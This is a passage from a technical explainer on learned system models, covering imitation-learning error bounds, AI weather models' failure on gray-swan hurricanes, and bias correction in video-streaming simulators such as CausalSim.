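A low adversarial loss also depends on what the discriminator can detect. In their analysis of copied controllers, Xu and colleagues give the extreme case of a discriminator that returns the same score for everything, so the measured difference between copy and expert is zero however badly the copy performs. A more flexible discriminator detects more of the differences that affect reward, but it needs more records for its scores to hold on new data.

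### Three robots and 20 recordings

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained a cloned model and an adversarial model of each robot from 20 recorded trajectories. They measured each model's error by comparing a controller's total reward in the model with its total reward in the simulator, using a discount of 0.999. The adversarial model had the smaller error on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, the cloned model's error did not fall during training, which they attributed to overfitting.

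That explanation weakens the experiment as a test of the theory. Overfitting comes from too few records for the size of the model, and it would hurt predictions over a short horizon too. The experiment also used only one discount for the system models, so it does not show how either error grows with the horizon. A conference reviewer of Xu and colleagues' paper called the results for learned systems ambiguous and asked what they were meant to show.

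They tested the models only with the controller that had collected the data. This makes the second term of each bound zero, which is the most favourable case. The room model with the wrong sign for its heater would also have passed this test, because its rollouts were correct under the original controller.

The proofs also assume a finite number of states, while these robots follow deterministic equations in continuous quantities such as joint angles. A model that spreads its probability over a range of angles gives the exact true angle a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite and the Jensen–Shannon divergence takes its largest value, so both bounds exceed the largest possible gap. The adversarial models' smaller error is still useful evidence, but the bounds do not explain it.

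The experiment on copied controllers varied the horizon by using discounts of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. With three recordings per robot, cloning fell behind GAIL as the effective horizon grew. It was competitive again when given many recordings.

### Rewards that swing after the loss has settled

More data does not remove every problem. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found erratic results even after making cloning as easy as they could. They recorded 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps from a deterministic controller for Walker2d, a two-legged robot. The copy was a neural network of the same kind as the original, so it could represent the right answer.

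The loss on held-out data fell smoothly during training, but the reward in rollouts rose and fell sharply, even between one update of the weights and the next. The researchers then took a well-performing checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and moved its weights slightly in two directions that training might have taken. The loss again changed smoothly, while the reward jumped between high and low values.

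They traced the swings to training, where each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep jittering around a good solution. The jitter hardly affects a single predicted action, but over 1,000 steps of feedback it can determine whether the robot falls. Across 278 variations of the experiment, neither larger networks nor standard methods against overfitting fixed the problem. It also persisted when every update used newly recorded trajectories, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause.

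Larger batches and a rapidly shrinking step size did help, at a high cost in computing time. A cheaper remedy worked best: keep a running average of the weights and use that average as the controller. If $\theta_k$ is the set of weights after update $k$, the average is

$$\bar\theta_{k+1} = (1-c)\,\bar\theta_k + c\,\theta_{k+1} ,$$

where $c$ is a small number. Averaging reduced the swings in every setup they tried and never lowered performance.

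Block and colleagues explain the effect with a one-parameter model in which reward drops abruptly if the parameter is too far from its best value. Suppose the best value is 0, the drop occurs at a distance of 0.2, the step size is 0.1 and each training example has noise with variance 1. The expected loss settles within about 5% of its minimum, but 38% of checkpoints are farther than 0.2 from the best value. With a running average and $c = 0.01$, about 0.3% are.

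The researchers found the same effect in language models, which also take their own output as input, but they did not test learned models of a physical system. They trained models with 270 million parameters on simple children's stories. In one story, a boy and his dog want the same ball. After update 15,037, the model continued the story with the two sharing the ball. After the next update, it wrote instead that the ball fell into a pit and a friendly frog brought it back.

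A system model in a rollout has the same kind of feedback, so its checkpoints will probably vary too, at least where the system does not shrink errors by itself. An engineer can average the weights or compare checkpoints on rollouts. Averaging only removes the jitter, so it would not have helped the room model learn the heater's effect. That error came from a direction in which the logged data hardly varied.

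### When a longer horizon carries no penalty

The quadratic bound holds the error rate per step fixed while the horizon grows. In practice, longer recordings contain more examples, so the error rate may fall. Foster, Block and Misra used this fact in 2024 to show that cloning with the negative log-likelihood can avoid the horizon penalty. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarise the result. For a deterministic expert, $n$ recordings and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate controllers that includes the expert, the loss is at most of the order of

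$$\frac{T \ln|\Pi|}{n} .$$

The largest possible reward is also proportional to $T$, so the *share* of reward lost does not depend on the horizon. When the expert acts partly at random, the share is larger, on the order of $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$, but still does not depend on $T$.

Suppose the expert is deterministic and a candidate controller would depart from it somewhere in a fraction $p$ of all runs. The chance that the candidate agrees with all $n$ recordings is at most $e^{-pn}$. With a million candidates and 1,000 recordings, we can be 95% sure that every candidate with $p$ above 1.7% disagrees with at least one recording. Any candidate that matches every recording therefore stays exactly on the expert's path in at least 98.3% of runs, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

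This agrees with the older bound, $T^2\epsilon$. If a copy makes one mistake in 1.7% of runs, its error rate per step, $\epsilon$, is $0.017/T$. The bound is then $0.017T$, which is 1.7% of the largest possible loss.

It also agrees with the lower bound that Rajaraman and colleagues proved. In their setting, the expert may follow a different rule at every time step, so a longer task has more rules to learn. The number of candidate controllers is then $|A|^{|S|T}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$. Substituting this into the newer formula brings back the factor of $T^2$.

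### Continuous actions and exponential growth

The argument requires the copy to match the expert exactly, which is possible when the actions are words or moves in a game, but a motor's torque can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show how much difference this makes. From $n$ exact samples of a curve with a limited slope, a learner can estimate the whole curve to within about $1/n$, but in the worst case its estimate is never exactly right between the samples. In that case, a copied controller will depart from the expert at the first step of almost every run, and its error over the rest of the run depends on whether that small departure grows.

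It can grow exponentially, even when the system settles down by itself and the expert also keeps it stable. A version of their example has two state variables, $x$ and $y$, and two control inputs, $u$ and $v$. The real system is one of these two:

$$\text{System A:}\quad x' = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, \qquad y' = -0.3x + 0.6y + v$$

$$\text{System B:}\quad x' = -0.95x + 0.3y + u, \qquad y' = 0.6y + v$$

The primes mark the values one step later. With both inputs at zero, both systems return to rest. Each system has its own expert, which brings $x$ to zero in a single step. Suppose every recording starts with $x = 0$. Both experts then apply $u = -0.3y$ and $v = 0$, $x$ stays at zero, and $y$ shrinks to 0.6 of its size at each step, so the two systems produce identical recordings.

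A copy has to reproduce $u = -0.3y$, but its response to $x$ is a guess. If it applies $u = kx - 0.3y$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1.2 + k$ in system A and by $k - 0.95$ in system B. The safest choice is $k = -0.125$, which gives a factor of size 1.075 in both systems. An error of 0.001 in $x$ then grows to about 1.4 in 100 steps. Setting $u = 0$ would have been safe in either system, but the copied term $-0.3y$ cancels the influence of $y$ on $x$ that had kept system A stable.

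In the full proof, the first step of some recordings includes a curve that no learner can copy perfectly, which causes the initial error. Over $T$ steps, the loss is then at least of the order of $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the recorded states, up to a fixed limit. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result applies to every method that learns only from the recordings, as long as the copy responds smoothly to the current state and any randomness in its actions does not depend on the state. If the system is unstable without its controller, the factor becomes $2^T$ and the result applies to every kind of copy, provided the system has enough state variables.

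In an experiment on the stable version, a cloned controller's error in rollouts rose during training as its validation loss fell. Purely random actions did better over long runs than any learned controller in the comparison, because the system kept absorbing the disturbances.

Both lower bounds require that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics. A learner that knew the real system was A could choose $k = -1.2$ and remove the error in one step.

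### Wider data, action chunks and binned actions

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's recordings are spread smoothly over the surrounding states and the expert keeps the system stable. The loss is then at most the error on the log times a factor proportional to the horizon. In the example, a few recordings that start with $x$ slightly off zero would be enough to identify the real system.

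Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, propose adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the log includes the expert's responses to small deviations. They prove that this prevents the error from growing exponentially, even if the system is unstable without a controller. The noise only has to excite the directions of the state in which the copy's mistakes would push the system, and noise in the actions does this automatically. By contrast, identifying a system model requires persistently exciting signals, which excite every direction of the state. On HalfCheetah, enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly ask the expert for corrections.

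If the system is stable by itself, the log can stay as it is. The copy can predict a sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, and carry out the whole sequence before it reads the state again. The copy then has fewer chances to respond wrongly to its own errors, and the system's stability makes those errors fade. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent the errors from growing exponentially. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the copy only sends target positions, which a fast built-in controller tracks.

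In practice, chunks also help for other reasons. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained copies of human operators on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. A copy that chose one action at a time, from a camera image several steps old, did as well as one that carried out whole chunks. It still made a decision at every step, so making fewer decisions does not explain the benefit of chunks.

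The image from ten steps earlier also predicted the operator's action more accurately than the current one. Bain and Sammut similarly had to allow for a pilot's reaction time. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the benefit to variety, because a network trained on chunks learns to predict an action from images of many different ages and so behaves like a group of models whose errors average out. When they trained such a group explicitly, it outperformed chunking in many tasks.

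Another approach, used in many robot controllers, is to divide each continuous action's range into bins and predict a bin with the same loss that language models use for words. Rounding actions to bins adds an error that more data can't remove. Cao and Xie prove that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the controller assigns nearly the same bin probabilities in similar states.

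Equal-width bins meet these requirements more reliably than bins chosen by a trained network. Learned bins can have a small average rounding error on the log but still put two nearly identical states in very different bins, so a small deviation can cause a large change in the action. Cao and Xie also propose learning a model of the system alongside the controller, which removes the smoothness requirement.

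### Which results apply to system models

The growth rates differ because they rest on different assumptions. The table lists the conditions on the copied controller and what would have to be true for the same result to hold for a system model.

| Conditions for a copied controller | Loss over $T$ steps | Equivalent for a system model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate per step, no recovery (Ross and Bagnell) | Up to $T^2\epsilon$ | Fixed rate of wrong next states, same controller as in the log |
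| Discrete actions, expert among the candidates, complexity independent of $T$ (Foster and colleagues) | Proportional to $T$, so a constant share of the reward | Discrete states, real system among the candidates, same controller |
| Continuous actions, narrow log, stable but unknown system, smooth copy (Simchowitz and colleagues) | At least $1.05^T$ times the error on the log, up to a limit | No direct equivalent if the controller's code is available |
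| Continuous actions, well-spread log (Simchowitz and colleagues) | At most about $T$ times the error on the log | Real system stable under the controller, log spread over nearby states |

In a rollout, the system model takes the place of the copied controller, and the real controller's response takes the place of the system's dynamics. When the controller is fixed, the first two results apply directly. They are most relevant to systems with discrete states, such as software, where a prediction can be exactly right.

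System models have an advantage here because engineers usually have the controller's code, as they did with the LEGO car. Learning a system model with a known controller is like copying a controller with known dynamics. Rajaraman and colleagues found that knowing the dynamics lowers the achievable loss for a deterministic expert from about $|S|T^2/N$ to at most $|S|T^{3/2}/N$. This knowledge also removes an assumption behind the exponential lower bounds. If the real system is stable under the controller, an engineer can run each candidate model with that controller and reject any whose rollouts diverge.

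The advantage disappears when the engineer tests a different controller. The common log of systems A and B is consistent with a coefficient of $x$ of either 1.2 or −0.95, so a model fitted to it can't predict what a controller that moves $x$ will do. This is the same weakness as in the heated room, and no choice of loss corrects it. The guarantee for discrete states also fails, because the new controller may lead to states that the recordings don't cover.

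Among the remedies, action chunks correspond to direct multi-step models, which suit a planner that fixes its actions in advance. A controller that responds to every state can't use these models in the same way, because it needs a prediction at every step. Binning corresponds to models that divide each state variable into bins and predict a probability for each bin, although the rounding error then enters the simulated state.

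Adding noise to the actions helps both kinds of model, but they need different records of the action. A copied controller learns to predict the action that the expert intended before the noise was added, while a system model must take as input the action that the machine actually received. If the log of the heated room listed only the intended power, every row would again satisfy $u = -0.8s$, and the system model would lose the benefit of the noise.

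## A weather model trained without strong hurricanes

Adding noise to the actions can fill gaps in a log only if somebody controls the system. Nobody controls the atmosphere, so a learned weather model depends on the weather that occurred during the recorded years, which may include nothing like the next major storm. Climate scientists use the term *gray swan* for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

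In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong tropical cyclones (the general name for hurricanes and typhoons) from the training data of a global weather model. They then retrained the model from random weights and tested it on the strongest storms of later years.

### Past weather as training pairs

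The model, FourCastNet, is a neural network. Its state $x(t)$ is a snapshot of the whole atmosphere, made up of 20 quantities, including pressure and wind, at about a million points a quarter of a degree apart. It predicts the snapshot six hours later:

$$\hat{x}(t + 6\,\text{h}) = M_\theta(x(t)) .$$

The model takes no action as input. A five-day forecast is a rollout of 20 steps.

The snapshots come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. There are four a day from 1979 to 2015, or about 54,000 in total. Each is the input of one training pair and the target of another. The model trains mostly on single steps, then has a shorter second stage of training on two steps in a row. Sun and colleagues also added random noise to the inputs, as GameNGen's developers did, and found that rollouts needed it to stay stable.

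### Five training sets

Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. In ERA5, a minimum pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Category 3 or above on the five-category hurricane scale, and a minimum below 970 hPa to Category 5. ERA5 tends to underestimate storms' strength, so these thresholds apply only to its data.

The researchers made five training sets. "Strong storm" in the table means a pressure below 988 hPa.

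| Training set | Snapshots removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 0% |
| No strong storms | All with a strong storm anywhere in the tropics | 25% |
| Random removal | As many as in the row above, but none with a strong storm | 25% |
| No strong Pacific storms | Those with a strong storm in the tropical Western Pacific | About 13% |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Those with a strong storm in the tropical North Atlantic | About 2% |

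Removing a storm also removes the rest of the world's weather at that time. The random set controls for this because it loses just as much data but keeps every strong storm.

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights, for a total of 25. Each took about a week to train on four graphics processors. The test storms were the 20 in ERA5 that reached Category 5 between 2018 and 2023, including 13 in the Western Pacific and four in the North Atlantic. Every network made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting states, which gave 5,100 forecasts per training set for each stage of development at which forecasts began.

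### Forecasts that stop near the edge of the data

Hurricane Lee became a Category 5 storm in September 2023, after its winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Networks trained on the full or random sets forecast this intensification about a day late, but Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all of their 255 forecasts. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly strengthened again. Its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, so these networks forecast a moderate Category 3 storm.

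The other storms followed the same pattern. The networks trained without strong storms had some success for the first day when the forecast began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa. The intensification then slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa, almost 10 hPa short of Category 5. If the forecast began a day after the crossing, the starting state was already outside the training data, and the networks predicted that the storm would weaken. No forecast reached the lowest pressure that ERA5 recorded for the storm. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the rollout had become unstable and was about to break down.

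These rollouts usually failed by returning to the range of the training data. This is harder to notice than the errors that can keep growing in a simulated pendulum, because the forecast looks like a normal forecast of an ordinary storm.

The networks trained on the random set did about as well as those trained on the full set, so having a quarter less data doesn't explain the failure. The remaining records were accurate, so the failure came from a gap in coverage rather than biased data.

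Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, an early model, because retraining is expensive. They expect the result to hold for newer models that learn the same kind of mapping. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment that supports this expectation. In 2019, Scher and Messori trained a network on the Lorenz-63 equations, a simple chaotic system. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when the training data covered all of its states, but did very poorly in any region they had left out.

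### Similar storms in other places

The training set without strong storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers had not removed cyclones outside the tropics. These did not help the network learn about strong tropical cyclones, because pressure and wind develop differently in the two kinds of storm. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses in rising air, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Cyclones at higher latitudes get their energy from the temperature contrast between warm and cold air masses, and their winds are often light where the pressure is very low.

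Training on strong *tropical* cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong Pacific storms forecast intensification for all 13 Pacific test storms, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. Networks trained without strong Atlantic storms also forecast intensification for all four Atlantic test storms. This transfer between oceans surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly contain location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

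Both versions still did worse than the full one, though, so the transfer was incomplete. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because both versions had fewer intense storms to learn from. This explanation is plausible for the Pacific, which accounted for about half of the removed data, but less so for the Atlantic, which accounted for only 9%. Some of what the networks learned may therefore have been specific to a region, although four Atlantic storms are too few to be sure.

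Coverage thus depends on whether the data contain the same *dynamics*, meaning the way the quantities in the state change together. A pressure of 960 hPa may be common in the data but absent from the tropical cyclones there. An event can also be unprecedented in one place but resemble events elsewhere in the data. In April 2024, Dubai had roughly twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. According to Messori and colleagues, a follow-up by Sun's group attributes this to similar events elsewhere in the data and calls it "translocation".

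The same applies to a storm's path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Khanun was in a well-recorded ocean, but its turn was unusual.

### Why average scores hid the gap

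The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on the usual measures of forecast skill. The study's *Supporting Information* (2025) shows that their accuracy was similar for upper-air pressure patterns and winds, both globally and in the tropics alone. They also did equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms, and on the tracks of the Category 5 storms whose strength they got wrong.

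This is mostly because strong storms cover too few grid points to affect the average error much. Suppose a forecast's pressure error is 1 hPa everywhere except in the core of a strong storm, where it is 20 hPa. The core covers about 120 of the million grid points, and a quarter of all snapshots contain such a storm. Points with the larger error then make up about 0.003% of the total, and they raise the mean squared error by only 1.2%. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of grid points inside any tropical cyclone, weak or strong, at about 0.5%.

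The training loss is an average of the same kind. If strong storms are a small share of the data, errors on them add little to the loss. An engineer can correct this by giving those points more weight or training on those snapshots more often. No weighting can help if the data contains no strong storms. The loss then cannot distinguish between models that predict such storms differently, just as it could not determine the heater's effect in the heated room.

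Squared error is also a problem because a model minimises it by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, as with the open window in the heated room. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 40 hPa at one of two places, each equally likely. The table compares three forecasts by their total squared error over both places.

| Forecast | Error if the storm is at A | Error if it is at B | Average |
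|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm at A | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| No storm | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Half a storm at each place | 800 | 800 | 800 |

A forecast that puts a full-strength storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where it put the storm and once where the storm occurred. A forecast of two weak storms scores best, even though that outcome cannot happen. A model trained this way will therefore tend to make storms too weak even if its data contain plenty of strong ones, and the networks trained on the full set underestimated the test storms somewhat. But all the networks were trained with the same loss function, so smoothing does not explain why those trained without strong storms did so much worse.

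### AI models as hurricane forecasters

AI models are now among the best hurricane forecasters in operation. In the 2025 Atlantic season, they predicted tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast at nearly every lead time, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In September, Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model was the most accurate so far in the 2026 season. Its track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones at five days, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate.

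These results are consistent with the experiment. A storm's track depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which are common in any year's data, and even the networks trained without strong storms predicted tracks well. Operational models also train on records that include strong hurricanes, as did Sun and colleagues' full version, which forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. Finally, a season's score is an average over storms that mostly resemble earlier ones, so it is little evidence of how well a model would forecast a hurricane stronger than any in its training data.

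AI models have been worse at forecasting a storm's strength than its location. Chalumeau and colleagues compared them with the physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states) run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, DeepMind's FGN model gave a higher probability to the storm's actual location than the ensemble did. But FGN's peak winds were usually too weak, and the ensemble's were closer to the reference. Lowry's results for 2026 suggest that this limit is not permanent.

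### Record heat, cold and wind

The removal experiment leaves a much larger gap than real training data usually have, so it helps to also test models on recent record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the weather at a point on land broke that point's 1979–2017 record for the month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though neighbouring points often broke records in the same event.

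Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models were mostly more accurate on average weather, but HRES was more accurate on all three kinds of record at almost every forecast range. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

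Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison is unequal because models trained on squared error predict an average, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome, which can be extreme. In their data, HRES also had a much smaller error on records than the average of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Part of the AI models' disadvantage may therefore come from comparing an average with a single simulation, although HRES's finer resolution may also help it.

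They instead compared ensembles with other ensembles, using record heat in 2022. The table shows how often the observed temperature was above every forecast in the ensemble, at lead times from half a day to five days.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast |
|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% |
| GenCast (AI) | 11–21% |
| FGN (AI) | 9–17% |

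Statistical correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's misses, so the misses came more from bias and too narrow a spread than from an inability to simulate extreme heat. The AI models still gave better probabilities for records than the corrected ensemble. Their lead was smaller and less consistent when Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, but it remained when they used readings from 5,778 weather stations.

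Wessel and colleagues show that AI models can forecast many local heat records well, but they neither show nor claim that the models can extrapolate to new dynamics. A record July temperature in London may be ordinary elsewhere and arise there from similar weather. The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' records, some of which may have had close counterparts in other regions. Physics World reports that their team is now testing probabilistic models as well.

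A second removal experiment had a more encouraging result. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called StormGen, trained on rainstorms in southeast Texas without 96 records of the longest and most intense rain, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 possible continuations from the first hours of each omitted storm. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its actual duration and its peak rainfall.

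StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet because its users specify what kind of storm to produce. In this test they requested an extreme one, without giving the missing storm's duration or intensity. The result shows that a model can combine familiar patterns into a storm larger than any in its data, but not that it would have predicted such a storm.

### Adding extremes to the data

Changes to training can help with events that are rare in the data but present. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes HiRO-ACEv2, which imitates a detailed physics-based simulation of the global atmosphere. Its developers changed how training selects and weights the data and how the model generates its output. The resulting model closely matches the simulation's rainfall and wind up to the 99.9999th percentile, which only one value in a million exceeds.

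When the training data lacks an event, examples have to be added. Sun and colleagues favour producing them with physics-based simulation, since a learned generator may not produce realistic storms outside the range of its own data. Simulating ordinary weather until an extreme storm appears would take too long, so they suggest *rare-event sampling*, in which the computer repeatedly drops the runs heading towards ordinary weather and continues variations of those more likely to produce an extreme storm. A fast AI model can help to choose the runs. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) applies this approach to a physics-based climate model.

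Another method starts from a real storm. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradient descent to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would give it a track like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012). The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They obtained similar results from four other hurricanes and propose using such storms as training data. The method uses a weather model to simulate the altered storm, so any error the model makes on extreme storms would pass into the new data.

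Little direct evidence yet shows that adding simulated extremes to the training data improves forecasts. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and describe training on simulations of warmer climates as largely untested. The best indirect evidence comes from Sun and colleagues' ocean experiments, where training on strong storms from one basin improved forecasts in another. Simulated storms might also help if their dynamics are right and they fit into a realistic snapshot of the rest of the world's weather.

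Another common proposal is to add physical laws to the loss. Sun and colleagues checked whether FourCastNet's forecasts obey one such law. In a real tropical cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward pull of the pressure difference nearly balances the outward effects of rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the training data included strong storms. The version trained on the full data still forecast strong storms, so enforcing the balance might not make up for missing examples.

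Combining a learned model with a physics-based one has produced clearer gains. The learned model supplies the large-scale weather, which it predicts well, and the physics-based model computes the intense local details. Messori and colleagues report a case in which researchers used Pangu-Weather's forecasts to drive a regional physics-based model of the July 2023 floods in northern China. This combination gave useful forecasts of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when a global physics-based model drove the same regional model.

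## Video streaming logs: plentiful data, biased by the controller that collected it

The weather networks failed on strong storms because their records contained none. Even a log that contains every situation and action many times over can produce a wrong model if the controller's choices depend on something that also affects the outcome and is missing from the model's inputs, such as the outdoor temperature in the log of the heated room. Video streaming logs have this bias on a large scale. In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2023) measured how much it distorts simulators' predictions and found a way to correct it.

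### How a player chooses video quality

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk at several qualities. The player on the viewer's device downloads one chunk at a time into a buffer of video ready to watch. Before each download, an adaptive bitrate (ABR) rule picks the quality. Higher-quality chunks are larger and take longer to download, and playback stalls if the buffer runs out before the download finishes.

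Here the ABR rule is the controller, the chosen quality is the action, and the player and network are the system. Most of this system is simple arithmetic. If the buffer holds $b$ seconds of video, and the next chunk has a size of $q$ megabits, lasts $c$ seconds and downloads at $m$ megabits per second, the buffer afterwards holds

$$b' = \max\left(b - \frac{q}{m},\, 0\right) + c .$$

Only the speed $m$ is uncertain. It depends on network conditions that the player cannot observe directly, such as congestion. It also depends on the chosen quality, because a connection speeds up gradually and a small file may finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed.

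### Why low quality seems to slow downloads

ABR rules lower the quality when recent downloads have been slow, so low-quality chunks come mostly from poor connections. In this invented example, half of all connections are good and half are poor, and low quality reduces the speed by 10% on both. Speeds are in megabits per second.

| Connection | Speed at high quality | Speed at low quality | Chunks for which the rule picks low quality |
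|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10% |
| Poor | 2.0 | 1.8 | 90% |

The log contains the quality and speed of each chunk but not the type of connection. Nine in ten low-quality chunks come from poor connections, and nine in ten high-quality chunks from good ones, so the average logged speeds are

$$\text{low: } 0.9 \times 1.8 + 0.1 \times 9.0 = 2.52, \qquad \text{high: } 0.1 \times 2.0 + 0.9 \times 10.0 = 9.20 .$$

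A model trained with squared error to predict speed from quality will predict these two averages. Its predictions imply that low quality slows downloads by 73%, when the true effect is 10%. More logs from the same rule would not correct or reveal the mistake, as with the heated room.

An engineer then uses the model to test a rule that always picks high quality, which needs 4 megabits per second to play smoothly. The model predicts a throughput of 9.2, which would be enough for everyone. The actual average is 6.0, and half the viewers get only 2.0, so their video stalls constantly.

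Adding recent speeds to the model's inputs would reduce this bias, because they indicate the type of connection. If the model had all the information the rule used, the bias would disappear. But if the rule follows a fixed formula, those inputs fix the quality it chooses, so the data can't determine the effect of quality, just as it couldn't determine the heater's effect in the two-parameter room.

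### Replaying the recorded speeds

Engineers often use a *trace-driven simulator*, which replays the recorded speeds instead of predicting them and uses the buffer equation to compute what would have happened under another rule. This preserves each viewer's network conditions, but it assumes that the speed would have been the same at any quality. In the example, replaying a low-quality session at high quality gives speeds of 1.8 and 9.0 instead of the true 2.0 and 10.0.

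Replay is fast and still common. *ReForge* (2026), which uses a language model to revise ABR rules, tests each revision in the trace-driven simulator from Pensieve, an earlier system. On a graphics processor, it can simulate 8,192 sessions in 0.53 seconds. It runs the old and new rules on identical sessions, so most chance differences cancel. But replay errors may not cancel, because they depend on the video quality each rule picks.

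These errors can be much larger than 10%. *CellTwin* (2026) compares a video player on a live 5G network with the same player on a replayed recording. With the recording, the player greatly overestimated the network's capacity. On the live network, it received less capacity for each chunk and chose a much lower bitrate. A mobile network continually adjusts each sender's capacity in response to that sender's traffic, which a recording can't do.

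### Estimating the hidden conditions

Alomar and colleagues treat simulation as filling in a table. Each column is a moment in the log, each row is a possible video quality, and each entry is the download speed that would have resulted from choosing that quality at that moment. Only one entry per column is known, because the player downloaded each chunk at only one quality.

In the example, we can write the speed as $m = z_a u$, where $u$ is the hidden network condition and $z_a$ is a factor for the chosen quality. We set the factor for high quality to 1 and call the factor for low quality $z$. Every logged speed then gives an estimate of the hidden condition, $\hat{u} = m / z_a$. But any positive value of $z$ reproduces the logged speeds exactly, so the one-step loss can't determine $z$.

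CausalSim gets the missing information from a trial that randomly assigns each viewer a rule. In a large trial, every rule's group has nearly the same mix of good and poor connections. If the estimated conditions $z$ differ between groups, the estimate must be wrong.

Suppose a second, more cautious rule picks low quality for every chunk on poor connections and half the chunks on good ones. The average estimates for the two groups are

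$$\text{first rule: } 4.6 + \frac{1.26}{z}, \qquad \text{second rule: } 2.5 + \frac{3.15}{z} .$$

In each sum, the first number comes from high-quality chunks and the second from low-quality chunks. At $z = 0.5$ the averages are 7.12 and 8.80. They match only at $z = 0.9$, the true value, where both are 6.0. A low-quality download at 1.8 then gives a hidden condition of $1.8/0.9 = 2.0$, and the simulator correctly predicts a speed of 2.0 at high quality.

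CausalSim does this with neural networks, which can match more than averages:

1. An extractor takes the logged speed and chosen quality, and estimates the hidden condition.
2. A discriminator tries to tell from this estimate which rule the viewer had.
3. A predictor takes the estimate and the quality, and tries to reproduce what happened.
4. Training adjusts the extractor and predictor to make the predictions accurate while the discriminator fails.

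This discriminator separates the groups in the trial, whereas the one in GAIL separates simulated records from real ones. To simulate a new rule, the program takes the estimated hidden condition at each step of a logged session, uses the new rule to select the quality, predicts the speed and updates the buffer. Errors in the buffer can still accumulate, but the simulated network does not drift from the recorded one because each step's hidden condition comes from the log.

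### Ten months of streaming data

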